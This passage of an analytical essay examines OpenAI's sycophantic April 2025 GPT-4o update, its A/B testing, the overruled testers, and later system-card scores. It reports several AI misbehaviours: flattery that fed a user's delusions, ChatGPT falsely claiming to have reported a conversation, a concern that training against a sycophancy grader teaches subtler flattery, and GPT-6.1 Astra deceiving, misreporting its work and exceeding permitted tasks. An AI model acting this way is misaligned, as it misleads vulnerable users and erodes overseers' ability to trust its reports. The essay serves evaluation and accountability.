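OpenAI hasn't published the A/B test's size, length or results, so outsiders can't judge the test directly. Its size was probably not the main problem, because 0.1% of weekly users would be 500,000 people, far more than needed to detect a change in a behavior as common as praise.

The test's short length is a more plausible weakness. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blames too much focus on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. But a longer test with the same measures might not have helped, since people in the three-week experiment kept rating the sycophantic chatbot more highly. Social satisfaction was 0.2 standard deviations lower with that chatbot, a difference that about 390 people per arm would be enough to detect. To find such an effect, OpenAI would have had to ask people about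 their lives as well as about the replies.

Harm to a small number of vulnerable users is harder to detect, but a company of OpenAI's size could do it. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Detecting a doubling of that rate would take about 34,000 users per arm if the company could identify the signs without error, which it can't. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI wasn't yet searching conversations for signs of distress in April 2025.

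### Whether measurements should outweigh the testers

OpenAI says some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was "slightly off", but that it released the update because users in the A/B test had responded well. It says its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy because some testers were more concerned about tone and style. However, a member of the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had found HH off, and three employees told them it had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If that discussion took place before the release, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries imply, people inside the company had identified the fault and been overruled.

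Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, calls overruling the testers the biggest miss. That judgment benefits from hindsight, and whether the decision was a mistake at the time depends on how much weight each kind of evidence deserved.

Suppose 10% of updates make the model more flattering, and testers object to 60% of those but only 20% of the others. If testers object to an update, the probability that it makes the model more flattering rises from 10% to 25%. Suppose also that 90% of flattering updates do well in an A/B test, compared with 70% of the others. If the same update then does well in an A/B test, the probability rises to 30%. A good A/B result therefore can't reassure anyone about flattery, because flattering updates are more likely to get one.

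These numbers are invented, and changing one could change the conclusion. For example, if testers also object to 60% of sound updates, their objections are not evidence of a fault. OpenAI has never published how often its testers objected to updates that turned out well. Any team can keep that record by writing down each objection before release and checking later whether users found the same fault.

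### Which assumptions failed

OpenAI wrongly assumed that its tests covered the behaviors that matter and that user approval was a sign the update was good for people, and it has more or less admitted both mistakes. It also seems to have been wrong to trust the combination of changes, but the published evidence isn't enough to tell whether the combination or a single change caused the harm. Nobody outside the company can judge the size and length of the A/B test, or whether ignoring testers is usually a mistake.

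A sycophancy test alone might not have stopped the release. If the company let good usage figures outweigh the concerns staff raised about sycophancy beforehand, it might also have let them outweigh a bad test score, unless it had already agreed that the score could block a release.

### The case that the process worked

About five days passed between the start of the release and the end of the rollback. On one view, this is how a fast-moving product should work. Users found the fault for free, OpenAI reduced it with a prompt change within about two days of completing the release, and heavier checks would have delayed every good update to prevent an embarrassment over flattery. OpenAI partly agrees. It says that real use helps reveal subtle changes in tone, that its tests will sometimes lag behind, and that it will keep fixing problems quickly.

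This is partly right, especially for faults that do little harm while they last. But users caught HH quickly because its behavior was ridiculous. GG, the previous version, had been live for about a month without a rollback, and OpenAI went back to it to keep its gains in mathematics, science and coding. Altman was already getting strange emails in March from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had.

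In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025), former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler analyzed more than a million words of conversation between ChatGPT and Allan Brooks, whose experience took place mostly in May, after the rollback. For nearly a month, ChatGPT encouraged Brooks to believe that the world's fate was in his hands. When he asked it to report the conversation to OpenAI, it falsely claimed to have done so. One case can't show that GG's sycophancy was the cause, and very long conversations can weaken a model's safeguards by themselves. But the case does show that the behavior continued after the public complaints ended.

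A slower release, often suggested as a compromise, would have limited HH to about 5 million people that weekend if 1% of users had received it. But the A/B test had already given HH to some users without raising an alarm, perhaps because nobody knew that anything had changed. A slower release would have helped only if somebody had been reading the responses those users received. Testing HH on a few hundred stored posts would have taken less work than either a slower release or an A/B test, and would have delayed the update very little.

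### What OpenAI promised, and what has changed

OpenAI promised to treat hallucination (stating invented things as fact) and problems with personality or reliability as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B test looked good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, offer users an optional trial phase, give more weight to hands-on testing, and announce even subtle updates. Outsiders can check some of the tests but can't observe most of these decisions.

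OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), from that August, includes a sycophancy test on messages chosen to resemble real traffic. Lower scores are better.

| Model | Sycophancy score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, latest version | 0.145 |
| GPT-5, main model | 0.052 |
| GPT-5, reasoning model | 0.040 |

In early A/B tests, the main GPT-5 model was sycophantic 69% less often than GPT-4o with free users and 75% less often with paying users. The testing method had improved, because OpenAI was now measuring sycophancy directly in live traffic.

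However, OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. *GPT-5s Are Alive* considers the short-term change a large improvement but raises the worry that training against measured sycophancy will in time only make it subtler. If the grader that supplied the reward also produced the test scores, the model may have learned to avoid what that grader recognizes. The card doesn't specify whether the graders were the same. Human graders who had no part in the training could check for sycophancy that the grader missed.

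Later cards for ChatGPT's default models put more emphasis on emotional reliance, which is related to sycophancy but distinct from it. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced a test for emotional reliance in October 2025. The contents lists of OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (May 2026) and *GPT-5.6* (August 2026) include no sycophancy test. OpenAI may still run one internally, but the public can't follow the score from one default model to the next.

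The newer cards also report some losses. Simulated users hold long, deliberately difficult conversations with the model, and the score is the share of its messages that comply with policy.

| Test | Previous default model | GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 0.991 | 0.981 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.989 | 0.961 |
| Self-harm | 0.967 | 0.901 |

The share of messages that broke the self-harm policy rose from 3.3% to 9.9%, an increase OpenAI calls statistically significant. It released the model anyway, explaining that it had seen no increase in undesirable responses during online experiments. This resembles April 2025, when a good live result outweighed a warning. The live check was better this time because it looked for harmful replies instead of approval, and the offline conversations are much harder than normal use. But OpenAI doesn't give the size of the live check,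 and a small one could easily miss an increase in such rare replies.

In the May card, OpenAI had reported a similar gap between offline and live results and promised to investigate it. The share of messages that broke the emotional reliance policy rose from 0.5% for the older model to 3.7% for the newer one, which OpenAI described as not statistically significant. If messages were independent, about 310 per model would be enough to detect a rise that large with 80% power, so the test was probably small or its messages closely related. Chance may also have exaggerated the rise, since the August card lists the older model's failure rate as 1.3%, not 0.5%.

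Commercial pressure also remains. In October 2025, after some users complained that GPT-5 was colder, the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange", according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. The accompanying memo included a goal of raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year.

The best evidence that behavior tests can now stop a release came in September 2026. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that after internal tests, OpenAI abandoned a launch planned for October. GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and went beyond its permitted tasks. According to Free Press Journal's *More Deceptive Than Predecessor*, it did worse than the previous version on two unnamed safety evaluations.

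The new model was also less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is finished, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Persistence can lead to overstepping, since a model that pushes through obstacles will sometimes push through one that its user put there on purpose. Less than a month earlier, OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorized scope, so this behavior improved in one version and got worse in the next.

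In April 2025 OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that had good scores despite a known doubt about its behavior, and in September 2026 it held back GPT-6.1 Astra. The second decision was easier, though. Deception and unauthorized actions are more serious than flattery, OpenAI had tests that measured them, and its agents had broken into another company's systems that summer. No report mentions an A/B test in which users loved GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI has promised to block a release on qualitative evidence alone, even when user metrics are good, but that promise will be tested only when a model that people like makes its testers uneasy.
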